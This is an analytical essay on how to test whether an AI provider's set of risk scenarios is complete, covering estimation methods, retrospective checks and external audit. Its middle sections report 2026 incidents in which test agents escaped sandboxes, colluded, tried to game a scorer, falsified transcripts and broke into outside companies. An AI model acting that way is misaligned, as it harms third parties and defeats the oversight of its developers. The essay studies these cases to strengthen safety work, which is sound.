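Briand and colleagues recommend the jackknife, an estimator that allows some defects to be harder to find than others. Its simplest form adds to the defects already found a share of those that only one inspector noticed. Suppose four teams find 60 scenarios between them, and 28 of these are on only one team's list:

total = 60 + ¾ × 28 = 81

Four teams from different professions would therefore be a better minimum than two. In *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues report that most evaluations recommend the same estimator, but that more experience applying these methods in practice is needed.

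El Emam and colleagues studied a method that takes much less work. They asked 30 professional engineers at Bosch Telecom, who had just inspected code with a checklist, what percentage of the defects they thought they had found. The median error in the resulting estimates of total defects was zero, so the estimates weren't systematically too high or too low, although individual engineers could still be far off. A provider can ask its scenario teams the same question, but the engineers had an easier task because every defect was in the document they had just read. Even so, a literature review that El Emam and colleagues cite found that inspections catch an average of only 57% of defects.

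### How often people repeat one another

Now suppose the provider collects 100 proposals from many people, who may propose the same scenario, and 18 of the scenarios appear exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next proposal will be new is:

18 ÷ 100 = 18%

The reason is that if we treat each of the 100 proposals in turn as the last to arrive, exactly 18 would have been new. The mathematician I. J. Good published the estimate in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing.

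A hundred proposals leave considerable uncertainty. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gives a bound that allows the true chance to be 17 percentage points or more above its average in up to 5% of samples. With 1,000 proposals, that gap falls to about 5.5 points. The estimate also has sampling error.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, describe the estimate as a cautious guide to when to release software. It is cautious on average because a common defect may appear only once by luck, and the formula then counts it as a sign of undiscovered ones. In one simulation of a program with 20 equally common defects, after 25 encounters with defects, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true chance of meeting an undiscovered defect averaged 27.7%. But the estimate was at least as high as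 the true chance in only 53% of the runs, so a provider that used a single estimate as an upper bound would have been wrong in nearly half of them.

The meaning of the 18% depends on who produces the sample. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas contrast reports from users with fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs. With user reports, the estimate is the chance that the next user meets an unknown defect, while with fuzzing it is only the chance that the tool finds something new. Scenario proposals are more like fuzzing, so the 18% is the chance that the next proposal from similar people will be new. It is also the chance that the next attack will be new only if criminals choose each kind of attack as often as experts propose it, which is the assumption most likely to fail here.

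It is easier to estimate how much is missing for automated driving, because test cars can sample real traffic. If 200 of 10,000 recorded situations were each the only one of its type, the next situation would have about a 2% chance of being a new type, provided the cars kept to similar roads and weather.

In power grids, engineers can check the estimated total. *Estimating Cascading Failure Risk with Random Chemistry* (2014) describes an algorithm that searches a model of the Polish grid for small groups of components that would cause a blackout if they failed together. The algorithm found more duplicates as the search went on, and the rate of new finds gave an estimate of the total. Three estimates for pairs of components all settled at 540, which an exhaustive search confirmed as the true number. For groups of three, the estimate was approaching about 64,000. The algorithm could draw on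 a fixed list of components, which the hospital analysts don't have, and test any group by simulation.

### A run without anything new

A provider may care only about severe scenarios and ask for proposals until they stop producing new ones. Suppose 60 independent proposals in a row contain no new severe scenario. If the chance of a new one were p each time, a run like this would have a probability of (1 − p)⁶⁰. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

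p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 4.9%

The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of proposals, or 5% here. Bringing the limit below 1% would take 299 proposals in a row without a new severe scenario.

The weak point is the assumption that the proposals are independent. If 12 people make five proposals each, and each person's five are variations on one idea, the evidence is closer to that from 12 independent proposals than from 60, and the upper limit rises to 22%. Sixty answers from one language model to the same prompt may provide even less evidence.

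The analysts also have to decide in advance which 60 proposals will count. If they instead keep asking until 60 in a row contain no new severe scenario, they will eventually get such a run even if the chance of a new one stays at 5% per proposal. On average, this would take about 414 proposals and turn up some 20 new severe scenarios, which a report of only the last 60 would leave out.

### Hiding known scenarios

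In a hold-out test, the organisers hide some scenarios they already know and check whether a method finds them. Suppose they hide 12 from a new team, which finds nine:

recovery rate = 9 ÷ 12 = 75%

The 95% interval for the recovery rate is roughly 43% to 95%. If the same method had produced the list of 42, a recovery rate of 75% would suggest a total of 42 ÷ 0.75 = 56, with 14 missing. About 56 would be missing at the low end of the interval and about 2 at the high end. Hiding 48 scenarios and recovering 36 would narrow the interval to roughly 60% to 86%, but few providers will have 48 good scenarios that the team hasn't seen.

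This test assumes that the hidden scenarios are as hard to find as the undiscovered ones. The hidden ones are probably easier, since somebody has already found them. Some may have leaked, for example because a team member has heard of the incident or a language model was trained on text about it. The organisers can make the test harder by hiding scenarios that only one person proposed, or recent, unpublished ones written by an outsider.

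Murray and colleagues ran a similar test when they planted three false estimates to see whether their reviewer would notice them. A hold-out test is usually harder because people have to notice what is missing rather than errors in the material in front of them.

### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

The closest thing to a full-scale comparison of scenario lists comes from risk analysts in the chemical industry. In an exercise from 1988 to 1990, 11 teams analysed the same hazards and obtained very different results. Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou (2000) report in *ASSURANCE* that the exercise didn't show in enough detail where the differences came from. The ASSURANCE project, which ran from 1998 to 2001, tried to find out by having seven teams analyse the same ammonia storage plant. The teams received the same documents and visited the plant once, and each then identified the hazards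 by its own method.

Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues report in *EU Advances in identifying sources of uncertainty in risk analyses* that no two of the seven teams used exactly the same method. All seven identified the most severe accident scenarios, but each team also included scenarios that some of the others had left out. The organisers had to agree on 11 reference scenarios before they could compare the teams' calculations.

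This is fairly good evidence that competent teams can find the same major hazards using different methods. It is weaker evidence that they found all of them, because a major hazard that all seven teams missed wouldn't appear in the comparison. The worst hazards were also easy to see, such as a tank holding 15,000 tonnes of ammonia, which is on every plan of the site. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002) add in a footnote to *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* that it would be misleading to extend the finding to accident prevention, because the methods differ greatly in how well they identify possible hazards and the measures to prevent them. The project also excluded detailed analysis of human and managerial factors, which matter a great deal in the hospital example.

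Risk analyses may also agree because they draw on the same source. *Benchmark risk analysis models*, a Dutch comparison of five sets of tools, found few differences for events covered by the standard handbooks and larger differences where methods were less established. If seven AI companies work from one published taxonomy, their agreement will partly reflect that taxonomy.

Even when the ASSURANCE teams found the same scenarios, they estimated the risk differently. For a break in the connection between a truck and the plant's unloading arm, the highest estimated frequency was about 14,000 times the lowest. Estimates of how far a lethal concentration would spread after a pressurised tank burst ranged from 570 to 3,800 metres. But the teams that calculated probabilities largely agreed on which scenarios were most and least likely, so their rankings were more reliable than their probability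 estimates.

Some of the disagreement arose because teams meant different things by the same name. For a major leak from one supply pipe, one team considered 10 metres of pipe and another considered 1,000. For the rupture of the large refrigerated tank, one team assumed only the roof would fail, while another also considered a spill beyond the surrounding concrete wall. Lauridsen and colleagues gave their top rating, five stars, to only one source of uncertainty, the definition of the scenario.

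### What counts as the same scenario

Each test's result depends on the rule someone chooses for deciding when two descriptions are the same scenario. The next table applies three such rules to the same raw proposals. The fine rule separates attacks that differ in any technical step, the middle rule produced the results above, and the broad rule merges attacks with the same last safeguard.

| Test | Fine rule | Middle rule | Broad rule |
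|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 30 and 24 found, 6 shared: about 62 missing | 30 and 24 found, 12 shared: about 17 missing | 15 and 13 found, 10 shared: about 1 missing |
| Good-Turing | 45 of 100 appear once: 45% | 18 of 100 appear once: 18% | 4 of 100 appear once: 4% |
| Run of 60 | 5 new severe scenarios, so no run | Nothing new: below 5% | Nothing new: below 5% |
| Hold-out | 5 of 12 recovered: 42% | 9 of 12 recovered: 75% | 11 of 12 recovered: 92% |

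A provider that chose the rule after seeing the results could make almost any set look nearly complete. The broad rule isn't wrong, but the one item missing from its column is a whole category that could contain many different attacks.

For safety decisions, a sensible rule is to treat two scenarios as the same if the same safeguards would stop both and the harm is about equally severe. As with the earlier rule for admitting new scenarios, a different day of the week wouldn't normally make a scenario new. Because matches depend on the list of safeguards, analysts should review old matches whenever they add a safeguard.

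People may apply even a clear rule differently. For *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), researchers wrote 24 scenarios, each meant to illustrate one way generative AI can fail. Four experts chose the type of failure in each scenario, then read the researchers' explanation. At least three of the four accepted the explanation for 21 scenarios, but in six scenarios at least three had first chosen a type the researchers hadn't intended. Reading someone else's reasoning can evidently produce agreement that wasn't there before.

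Two people should therefore sort the proposals separately, without knowing which team wrote them and before discussing matches. The provider can then report how often they disagreed and repeat the calculations with a narrower and a broader matching rule. If the verdict changes with the rule, the calculations don't reliably support it.

### When the missing scenarios are the worst ones

The criterion for a comprehensive set requires an upper bound on the yearly rate of severe outages from undescribed scenarios, and none of these tests gives one. The 5% from the run without novelty is a chance per proposal and is unrelated to the earlier bound of 0.05 outages a year.

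To get from a count to a rate, the analysts have to assume something about the missing scenarios. Suppose the 42 scenarios that the two teams found cause 0.07 severe outages a year across the ten hospital networks. If the 17 missing ones are equally likely on average, they add:

17 × 0.07 ÷ 42 = 0.028

This is just below the 0.03 that the tolerance leaves for the missing scenarios, but it depends heavily on one attack, which accounts for 0.05 of the 0.07. If all the missing scenarios resemble the other 41, they add only about 0.008. If just one resembles the large attack, it alone adds 0.05 and takes the total above the tolerance. So the estimate of 17 missing scenarios doesn't settle whether the risk is acceptable.

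Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas similarly argue that ten software defects that users can reach only through an obscure menu threaten fewer people than one defect on the sign-in screen. But with attacks, the obscure route may be more dangerous because fewer people are watching it.

Experts may not find the worst scenarios first. The ASSURANCE teams did, but the size of the tanks gave them a good clue. The worst attack on hospitals might begin with a shared login at a maintenance firm, and nothing about that login would suggest that twenty hospitals could close.

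The analysts can at least count severe scenarios separately. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) gives a version of the Good-Turing estimate that covers only items of interest. If 3 of the 18 scenarios that appeared once are severe, the chance that the next proposal will be both new and severe is about 3%. The paper's algorithm makes this estimate for each expert and uses it to choose whom to ask next. If 4 of 10 proposals from scanner technicians are severe scenarios that appear only once, compared with 1 of 50 from security staff, the next request should go to the technicians, although ten proposals are too few to be sure that their rate will stay higher.

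### Applying the tests to AI

Nobody seems to have published a study that applies any of these tests to risk scenarios for general-purpose AI, although companies may have tried them privately. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) comes close in method, using Good-Turing reasoning to estimate how much of a machine-learning system's work involves conditions with too few examples in the data, or none. It covers ordinary operating conditions, such as those a sensor meets, so its estimate can show that a system is working in unfamiliar conditions but not that someone has overlooked a type of attack. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) has a subject closely related to risk scenarios, since it applies capture-recapture to networks of causes and effects.

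The permanent scenario-writing teams that Carpenter and colleagues propose could supply the data for the tests, because they would write new scenarios routinely. They would need to keep every proposal as first written, with its date and the person or team that proposed it. Most workshops merge similar ideas and keep only the final list, so nobody can later work out which scenarios were proposed only once or how much two teams overlapped.

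## Checking the set against what has happened

The estimates so far count scenarios that people propose, but criminals and AI agents may do things that nobody proposes. A provider should therefore also compare its set with real events. In a retrospective test, analysts take the scenario set as it stood on a given date, collect the events that happened afterwards, and check how many of them the set described. These events may include some that nobody had thought of, unlike the hidden scenarios in a hold-out test.

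### Rules to fix in advance

The provider shouldn't pick the events itself, because it will tend to remember the ones it foresaw. It can instead take every event above a stated severity from an outside register, such as the OECD's incident monitor. A register is better for finding events than for describing them. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), for instance, is an entry with a short summary labelled "AI generated". Coders, who compare events with scenarios, should take the facts from first-hand reports.

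People checking a scenario set can record each event on a standard form before they open the set. The Decoder lists what the evaluation organisation METR thinks an investigation should establish, including which models took part, which safeguards were active, whether copies of a model colluded, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. These would be good questions for the form.

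A document counts only if it is dated before the first sign of the event appeared inside the company, because staff who have seen an early sign can write it into a scenario.

The coders also need a written matching rule with three levels. Suppose the hospital set contains the scanner route, and the following year a maintenance firm tests its own agent. The agent crosses the firm's permanent connection by mistake, and a hospital network closes for four days.

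| Level | Question | Match with the scanner route? |
|---|---|---|
| Type of harm | Did the scenario end in the same kind of harm? | Yes, a long outage |
| Pathway | Would the main safeguard against the scenario also have stopped the event? | Yes, opening the connection only on request |
| Setting and actors | Did the scenario have the same kind of actor in the same kind of situation? | No, there were no criminals |

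All three answers have to come from the same scenario. Otherwise, coders can create a match by combining the harm from one scenario with the actors from another.

Two people then code every event without seeing each other's answers. Suppose they code 20 events for pathway. Both say yes to 8, both say no to 8, and they disagree on 4, with each saying yes to two of those. They agree on 80%, but because each says yes half the time, they would agree on 50% by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

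kappa = (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.6

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

If the coders settle on 8 pathway matches among 20 events, the set described 40% of the events, with a 95% interval of roughly 19% to 64%. Even a much higher percentage would mostly show coverage of small, frequent harms, because few years include a catastrophe to test against.

### Two sets of incidents in 2026

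In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It ran the tests in a closed environment, with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report, published that August, agents escaped the environment and picked up login details that other people had left exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible.

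Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they looked for ways to trick the automated scorer. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked.

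These figures are approximate. METR had to rely on AI agents, which it calls often unreliable, for much of the reading. The agents under test had also made small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts. The investigation also left out the earlier incidents during training.

After OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, the earliest in April, Anthropic's models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The test instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing firm had left the connection open. The models mostly took the real companies for part of the exercise. One older model continued after recognising that its target was real, while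 the newest stopped.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. A company that tests on this scale should expect several such events, even though that rate would look negligible in a per-run estimate. The two victims Anthropic had reached had noticed nothing, so these incidents would probably not have appeared in any register if the company hadn't searched for them.

The coders must also decide in advance how many events to count here. There were six runs, three incidents and one misunderstanding about the connection. Checking the connection before the tests would have prevented all three incidents, so the pathway rule counts them as one event. Counting them as three would exaggerate the effect of a single gap or success in the scenario set.

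On 8 May, two months before the break-in, an agent in an OpenAI training run tried and failed to reach the internet through an internal service. By 26 May other agents had succeeded, and an internal team had seen agents leaving one another messages. A scenario that OpenAI wrote in June could have drawn on these events, so the cut-off date for its documents is 8 May.

### What OpenAI had described beforehand

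OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, is dated 15 April 2025, so it meets the date rule. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, has no publication date in its text. Coders would need an archived copy to confirm it was in force by 8 May 2026, so its column in the table is provisional.

| Level | *Preparedness Framework* | *Frontier Governance Framework* |
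|---|---|---|
| Type of harm | Match: cyber-attacks | Match: cyber-attacks and loss of control |
| Pathway | Disputed: models get past the barriers that confine them | Disputed: a model evades its developer's controls |
| Setting: outsiders harmed during an internal test | Not described | Not described |
| Actors: many agents working together | Not described | Not described |

The pathway in the *Preparedness Framework* seems better coded as a non-match, though coders could disagree. The *Preparedness Framework* warns that capable, autonomous models might bypass OpenAI's sandboxing (the closed environment) or its monitoring, and it lists limited internet access among the possible safeguards. A coder could call this a match. But the stated consequence is that OpenAI could lose its ability to track and reduce other risks, and the document doesn't mention a break-in at another company. A team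 working from that consequence would protect its own oversight and would have less reason to ask which outsiders an escaped agent could reach.

The closest the document comes to describing agents acting together is a model "colluding with oversight models", the models meant to monitor it. In July, however, the agents colluded with other agents taking the same kind of test.

OpenAI can reasonably argue that this type of harm was out of scope. The *Preparedness Framework* covers only severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and the break-in caused far less. But agents could take the same route out of a test to a far more dangerous target, and a scenario about that target would have matched the July pathway.

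The gap in the setting probably comes from how OpenAI defined the scope of its two documents. For models with a high level of cyber capability, the framework requires safeguards against misbehaviour before large-scale internal deployment. It requires them during development only at the next level, Critical. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that OpenAI has released and "in some cases" internal ones. A research prototype drove most of the attack while being tested with its safeguards deliberately off, and neither document clearly covers a model in that situation.

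OpenAI found afterwards that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in these tests could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software of the ordinary ChatGPT product. A scenario about the product would therefore have been a poor guide to how the models behaved in the tests.

Published frameworks are summaries, and OpenAI may have had more detailed scenarios in its internal threat models. Outsiders can conclude only that the public documents didn't describe the July events closely. According to the European Commission's text of the Code of Practice, the AI Office receives each signatory's unredacted framework within five business days of its confirmation. The Office could repeat the test on this fuller version and request the scenarios behind it.

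Other companies' incidents are also useful test cases. If coders compare Anthropic's incidents with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the pathways match less closely than they do for OpenAI's own incidents, because the framework focuses on models that defeat a barrier, and in Anthropic's incidents someone had left the barrier open.

### Vague scenarios and hindsight

Vague scenarios score well in a retrospective test unless the coders guard against it. The *Frontier Governance Framework* describes loss of control as including a model "evading the controls of a model developer or user". That phrase fits the Hugging Face attack, but it would also fit an agent that copies itself to a rented server, or one that ignores an instruction to stop and deletes a hospital's backups. A set of scenarios this vague would match almost every later event and would hardly help anyone decide what to test.

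Coders can check whether matches come from loosely worded scenarios by altering the events. For each pathway match, someone rewrites the account so that the scenario's main safeguard would no longer have helped, then asks a new coder whether the scenario still fits. Suppose the hospital set has 10 pathway matches. If 7 of the altered accounts still match, most of the original matches came from loose wording. If only 1 does, the scenarios were specific enough that they could have failed to match, so the original matches are stronger evidence.

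Hindsight also inflates matches. A coder who knows that agents escaped in July will read an old sentence about sandboxing as a forecast of that escape, even if it had little influence on anyone's plans at the time. Independent coding doesn't remove this bias, because both coders have read the same news.

The best protection is to copy the harm, pathway, safeguards, setting and actors of each scenario into a dated table on the day the provider adopts the set. Later coders match events against the table alone, so they can't reinterpret the prose. For older sets, the organisers can look for coders who haven't followed the incidents. This may work for obscure events but is unlikely to work for the Hugging Face attack.

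Knowing the outcome also makes missed warnings look more obvious than they were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several signs. OpenAI says much the same about its early signals, but adds that this is clear in hindsight. We would need to know how many similar alerts the staff received that led to nothing to judge them fairly. The scenario set is easier to judge, because we only need to check whether it contained the pathway before May.

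### Scoring the steps

A provider doesn't have to wait for whole scenarios to come true. Most scenarios contain steps that could occur on their own, and analysts can forecast each step and score the forecast when the answer is known. The Brier score is the square of the error:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

The score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the step occurs and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 20% scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if the step occurs and 0.2² = 0.04 if it doesn't. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

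Here are four one-year forecasts for the hospital example, with illustrative numbers.

| Step | Forecast | Occurred? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody publishes a jailbreak that works on the provider's current model | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| An agent completes a whole intrusion in an independent test | 20% | Yes | 0.64 |
| Police find that a ransomware group has rented an agent | 30% | No | 0.09 |
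| An AI-assisted attack closes a hospital for more than 72 hours | 10% | No | 0.01 |

The average is 0.225, barely better than answering 50% to everything. One bad score is weak evidence of poor forecasting, since one in five steps given a 20% chance will occur even if the forecasts are exactly right. With 50 or 100 scored steps, the analysts can check whether the steps given about 20% occurred about 20% of the time. If they occurred 40% of the time, the estimators are probably too optimistic about steps of that kind, including in scenarios that haven't happened yet.

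Scored steps also show when a remote scenario is getting closer. Suppose that in April 2026 a provider had given each of these four steps a 20% chance, assuming the previous ones had happened:

1. Agents in separate tests exchange messages.
2. Agents reach the internet from a closed test.
3. Agents take control of an internal server.
4. Agents break into another company.

The full sequence would have had a 0.16% chance (0.2⁴), which is easy to ignore. At OpenAI, an internal team had seen signs of the first two steps by about 26 May, and responders found the third on 5 July. Under the same forecasts, the fourth step would have had a 4% chance at the end of May and a 20% chance on 5 July, six days before the break-in at Hugging Face. Even 20% would have been too low. Three steps with a 20% chance each should all occur only 0.8% of the time, so the provider would have had good reason to doubt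 its forecast for the fourth.

The method has two limits for this purpose. First, some steps depend on earlier ones, so nobody can score "the hospital's defences fail" until an agent gets that far. A provider can partly solve this by starting a trial break-in with the agent already past the first safeguards. Second, the Brier score hardly separates good forecasts from bad ones when the harm is rare. In a year without an outage, a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001 and a forecast of 0.1% scores 0.000001, although the first is at the hospital's tolerance and the second is a tenth of it.

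### When capability assumptions expire

Each scenario set rests on assumptions about what models can do, which may become false before anyone revises the set. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had no models at the Critical level. Sixteen months later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reported preliminary evidence that the company's upcoming model Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cyber-attacks.

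The Hugging Face attack also overturned assumptions about attackers. OpenAI concluded that organisations should stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction or proceeds one step at a time. The hospital analysts assumed human direction when they sorted criminals into amateurs, experienced groups and professionals. If the agent supplies the skill, an amateur's attack may be as hard to detect as a professional's, and the arrow from the criminals' skill to the hospital's detection may have to start from the agent instead. The analysts would then have to redo that part of the map, because raising a probability would not be enough.

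Writing every capability assumption as a forecast with a date makes it easier to check later. The European Commission's Code of Practice already requires something close to this. Under Measure 1.1, providers estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached, and they may give the estimate as a probability distribution. The Measure doesn't require the estimates to be scored, but anyone with access to them could do so. If a provider gave a 10% chance of reaching the next tier within a year and then reached it, the forecast would have a Brier score of 0.81.

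The forecast also needs a rule for deciding whether it was right. OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. The rule has to make clear beforehand whether such a precautionary decision counts as reaching the tier. Otherwise, a provider could choose whichever answer makes its forecast look accurate.

### What should trigger a revision

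Measure 1.3 of the Code of Practice requires a provider to assess its framework every 12 months from the date it places a model on the market, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe the framework has become inadequate. The European Commission's examples of such grounds include serious incidents and near misses, safeguards that have become much less effective, and materially changed capabilities. Incidents involving similar models also count, so OpenAI's disclosure could require other providers to reassess their own frameworks.

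The first sign at OpenAI came 64 days before the break-in at Hugging Face, so a yearly review on a random date would have had only about an 18% chance of falling between the two. The twelve-month period also starts only when a model reaches the market, and OpenAI never intended to release the prototype behind most of the attack. Near misses are therefore likely to matter more than the yearly deadline as grounds for a review.

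Measure 1.3 also applies to the framework, which describes the provider's general process, so a provider might pass the yearly check without changing its scenarios. The scenario set needs its own triggers, which for the hospital example might be:

| Trigger | What the analysts do |
|---|---|
| A real event matches no scenario at the pathway level | Add a scenario and look for others that the same safeguards would miss |
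| A safeguard fails, but another safeguard or luck prevents the harm | Re-estimate the failure rate in every scenario that relies on that safeguard |
| A step with a forecast of 20% or less occurs | Recalculate the scenarios that contain it and review the remaining steps |
| A model does something the set assumes it can't do | Reopen the pruning rules that rest on the assumption |
| Twelve months pass without any of these | Repeat the search for scenarios and the retrospective test |

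The second row defines a near miss. OpenAI had at least two in the weeks before the attack. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious network activity to agents in a cyber test, and the staff on call advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, they found that agents had taken control of an internal server. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't realise at the time how significant the messages between agents were. A near miss can start a revision only if somebody reports it to the people who maintain the scenarios. A rehearsal might have exposed this weakness earlier, but OpenAI's 2025 framework had deprioritised safety drills in favour of continuous red-teaming.

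How broadly the company responds also matters. After 5 July, OpenAI blocked the routes the agents had used, and it restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. The next day, agents found a different way to exchange messages through the same internal service. A revised scenario that described only the blocked routes would have been out of date within a day of the restart, but one in which agents in separate tests communicate through any service they share would have covered the new method too.

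Too many triggers for review can be as bad as too few. The July tests involved tens of thousands of agents, and if every minor attempt to get around a restriction triggered a review of the scenario set, staff would soon treat the reviews as a formality. A provider can review the set as soon as the first case of a new kind appears, and review it again for later cases of that kind only when their number exceeds a threshold set in advance.

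OpenAI's larger revision came after the July attack. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the company said on 18 August that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, after concluding that Astra might have reached the Critical level. The new version will presumably describe agents that escape from tests and work together. That would be an improvement, but the July attack can't be used to test the new version, because OpenAI will have written it knowing about the attack. The next retrospective test has to use only events after the new version's date.

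## What external validation would need to show

A provider can run every test described so far on its own scenario set. But it then decides which scenarios to hide, when two descriptions count as the same scenario and how good a result has to be, and it usually wants to release the model. External validation is a test of the scenario set by people independent of those who made it, with stated conditions for failure. Without such conditions, an outside review of a very poor set may produce only a list of suggestions.

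### Following a procedure and having an adequate set

A reviewer can check that a provider followed its own procedure without learning whether the scenarios are any good. In the hospital example, a reviewer checking the procedure would ask for the workshop minutes, the reason for removing each factor, the influence matrix and the names of the people who approved the pruning rules. The provider could hand over all of this even if nobody had thought of the scanners' maintenance firm. To test the scenarios themselves, the reviewer would have to look for a long outage that they leave out.

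AI companies' firmest promises of outside audits concern procedure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) compared the published safety frameworks of twelve AI companies. G42, an Emirati company, scored highest on external audit because it promised yearly checks of whether it complies with its framework. Anthropic came second. Its May 2025 policy promised a roughly yearly review, but only of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

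Under California law, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows what counts as a violation. The threat of a fine gives a company a reason to follow its procedure, but also a reason to write one that it can't easily break. For example, a company that has promised only "appropriate" scenarios would be hard to fine for missing one.

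Procedural checks are still worth doing because they take little effort, don't require a specialist in every kind of risk, and show whether the records needed to test the scenario set exist. The reviewer should report the procedural results separately from the results of that test, because readers may take a clean procedural audit as evidence that the scenarios are adequate.

### Six claims a reviewer can test

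A provider that calls its set comprehensive is making at least six claims, and each of them could turn out to be false.

| Claim | Evidence the reviewer needs | The claim fails if |
|---|---|---|
| The boundary omits no use the provider knows of | Product lists, large contracts, records of internal use and incident reports, compared with the written boundary | A known use lies outside the boundary and the provider has no dated, defensible reason for excluding it |
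| The method recovers known scenarios | A hold-out test with scenarios that the reviewer chose and the team hasn't seen | The team recovers less than a share fixed in advance, or misses a severe scenario that its factors should have produced |
| An independent team adds no severe scenario that changes the verdict | A search by people who haven't seen the provider's list, followed by blind matching | A new scenario survives attempts to refute it, and its highest reasonable probability takes the total above the tolerance |
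| The probabilities trace to evidence | A random sample of values, each followed back to its source and the person who estimated it | A value has no source, or the source doesn't support it, and a defensible correction changes the verdict |
| The undescribed part has an upper bound | The bound, its assumptions and a recalculation under the least favourable assumptions the reviewer can defend | The highest total exceeds the tolerance, or the bound is only the provider's guess |
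| A failed scenario would change a decision | A decision rule dated before the results, and a drill with the person who has to apply it | Nobody has the authority to act, or the provider changes the tolerance after seeing the result |

The reviewer should publish the pass thresholds for the last column before the work starts, such as the share of hidden scenarios that the team has to recover. Failing any one test should be enough to withhold validation. If the reviewer averaged the results instead, a scenario set with no bound on its undescribed scenarios could still score 83% by passing the other five tests.

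Reviewers also need a "not tested" option. If a provider won't show its records of internal use, nobody has confirmed the boundary, and the provider shouldn't be able to count the missing result as a pass.

A search that finds nothing is only as informative as the searchers are good. Suppose the reviewer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the hospital set lacks a scenario that would change the verdict. If the independent team would find such a scenario three times in four, a search that finds nothing lowers that chance to:

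(0.5 × 0.25) ÷ (0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5) = 20%

If the team would find it only 43% of the time, the chance falls only to 36%. The reviewer should therefore give the independent team a hold-out test too. Otherwise, a provider could get a clean result by accepting a weak team.

The claim about decisions is easy to neglect because it concerns people rather than scenarios. In the hospital example, the head of security is supposed to stop unverified customers from using the agent on outside computers once the risk passes the limit. The reviewer can test this by giving that person a realistic but invented result above the limit and watching what they do. If the head of security first has to ask three executives, one of whom is unavailable, the written rule gives less protection than it appeared to.

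With the numbers used so far, the hospital set would fail because its highest total, 0.12 severe outages a year, exceeds the tolerance of 0.1. The disconnected backups would bring that total below the tolerance, but the reviewer would still have to ask where the bound of 0.05 on undescribed scenarios came from.

### What companies have promised

Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for identifying risks was 16%, and the highest was OpenAI's 32%. No company scored above 10% for committing to look for unknown risks. Only Anthropic mentioned outside validation of threat models, which describe how an attacker might proceed. It did so only for the security of the model itself, stating in its policy that it expected audits of its protection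 against theft to cover these threat models.

None of the companies published probabilities or severity scores for its risk models, so an outsider would have no estimates to trace. The companies also made no promise to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference.

NVIDIA's framework uses nearly the standard wording for a stress test. In *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025) write that the company will test models against "extreme but plausible scenarios" that may lead to systemic risks. They say this ensures that the company considers both known and emergent hazards.

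Stelling and colleagues found little to support that assurance. NVIDIA lists four hazards (cyber-attacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and large-scale discrimination) but does not explain why it leaves out loss of control. It describes no method for working out how harms would occur, and it mentions no outside check of its risk models. Its testers look for kinds of failure the company has already named, so they are less likely to discover a new one. NVIDIA scored 14% for identifying risks. However, Simkin and colleagues state that the company was not developing frontier models at the time.

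NVIDIA's framework also shows why reviewers should trace numbers. It scores each hazard from 1 to 64 with this formula:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

In the worked example, the risk of disinformation starts at 49 and falls to 5 after three safeguards. Stelling and colleagues object that nobody explains why it falls that far or why 5 is acceptable. Frequency can be 1, 2, 3 or 4, and each of the other four items can be 0.5, 1 or 2, but no combination of those scores gives the starting figure of 49. The example may be only a template filled in by hand, but a reviewer who recalculated it would find the error in a few minutes.

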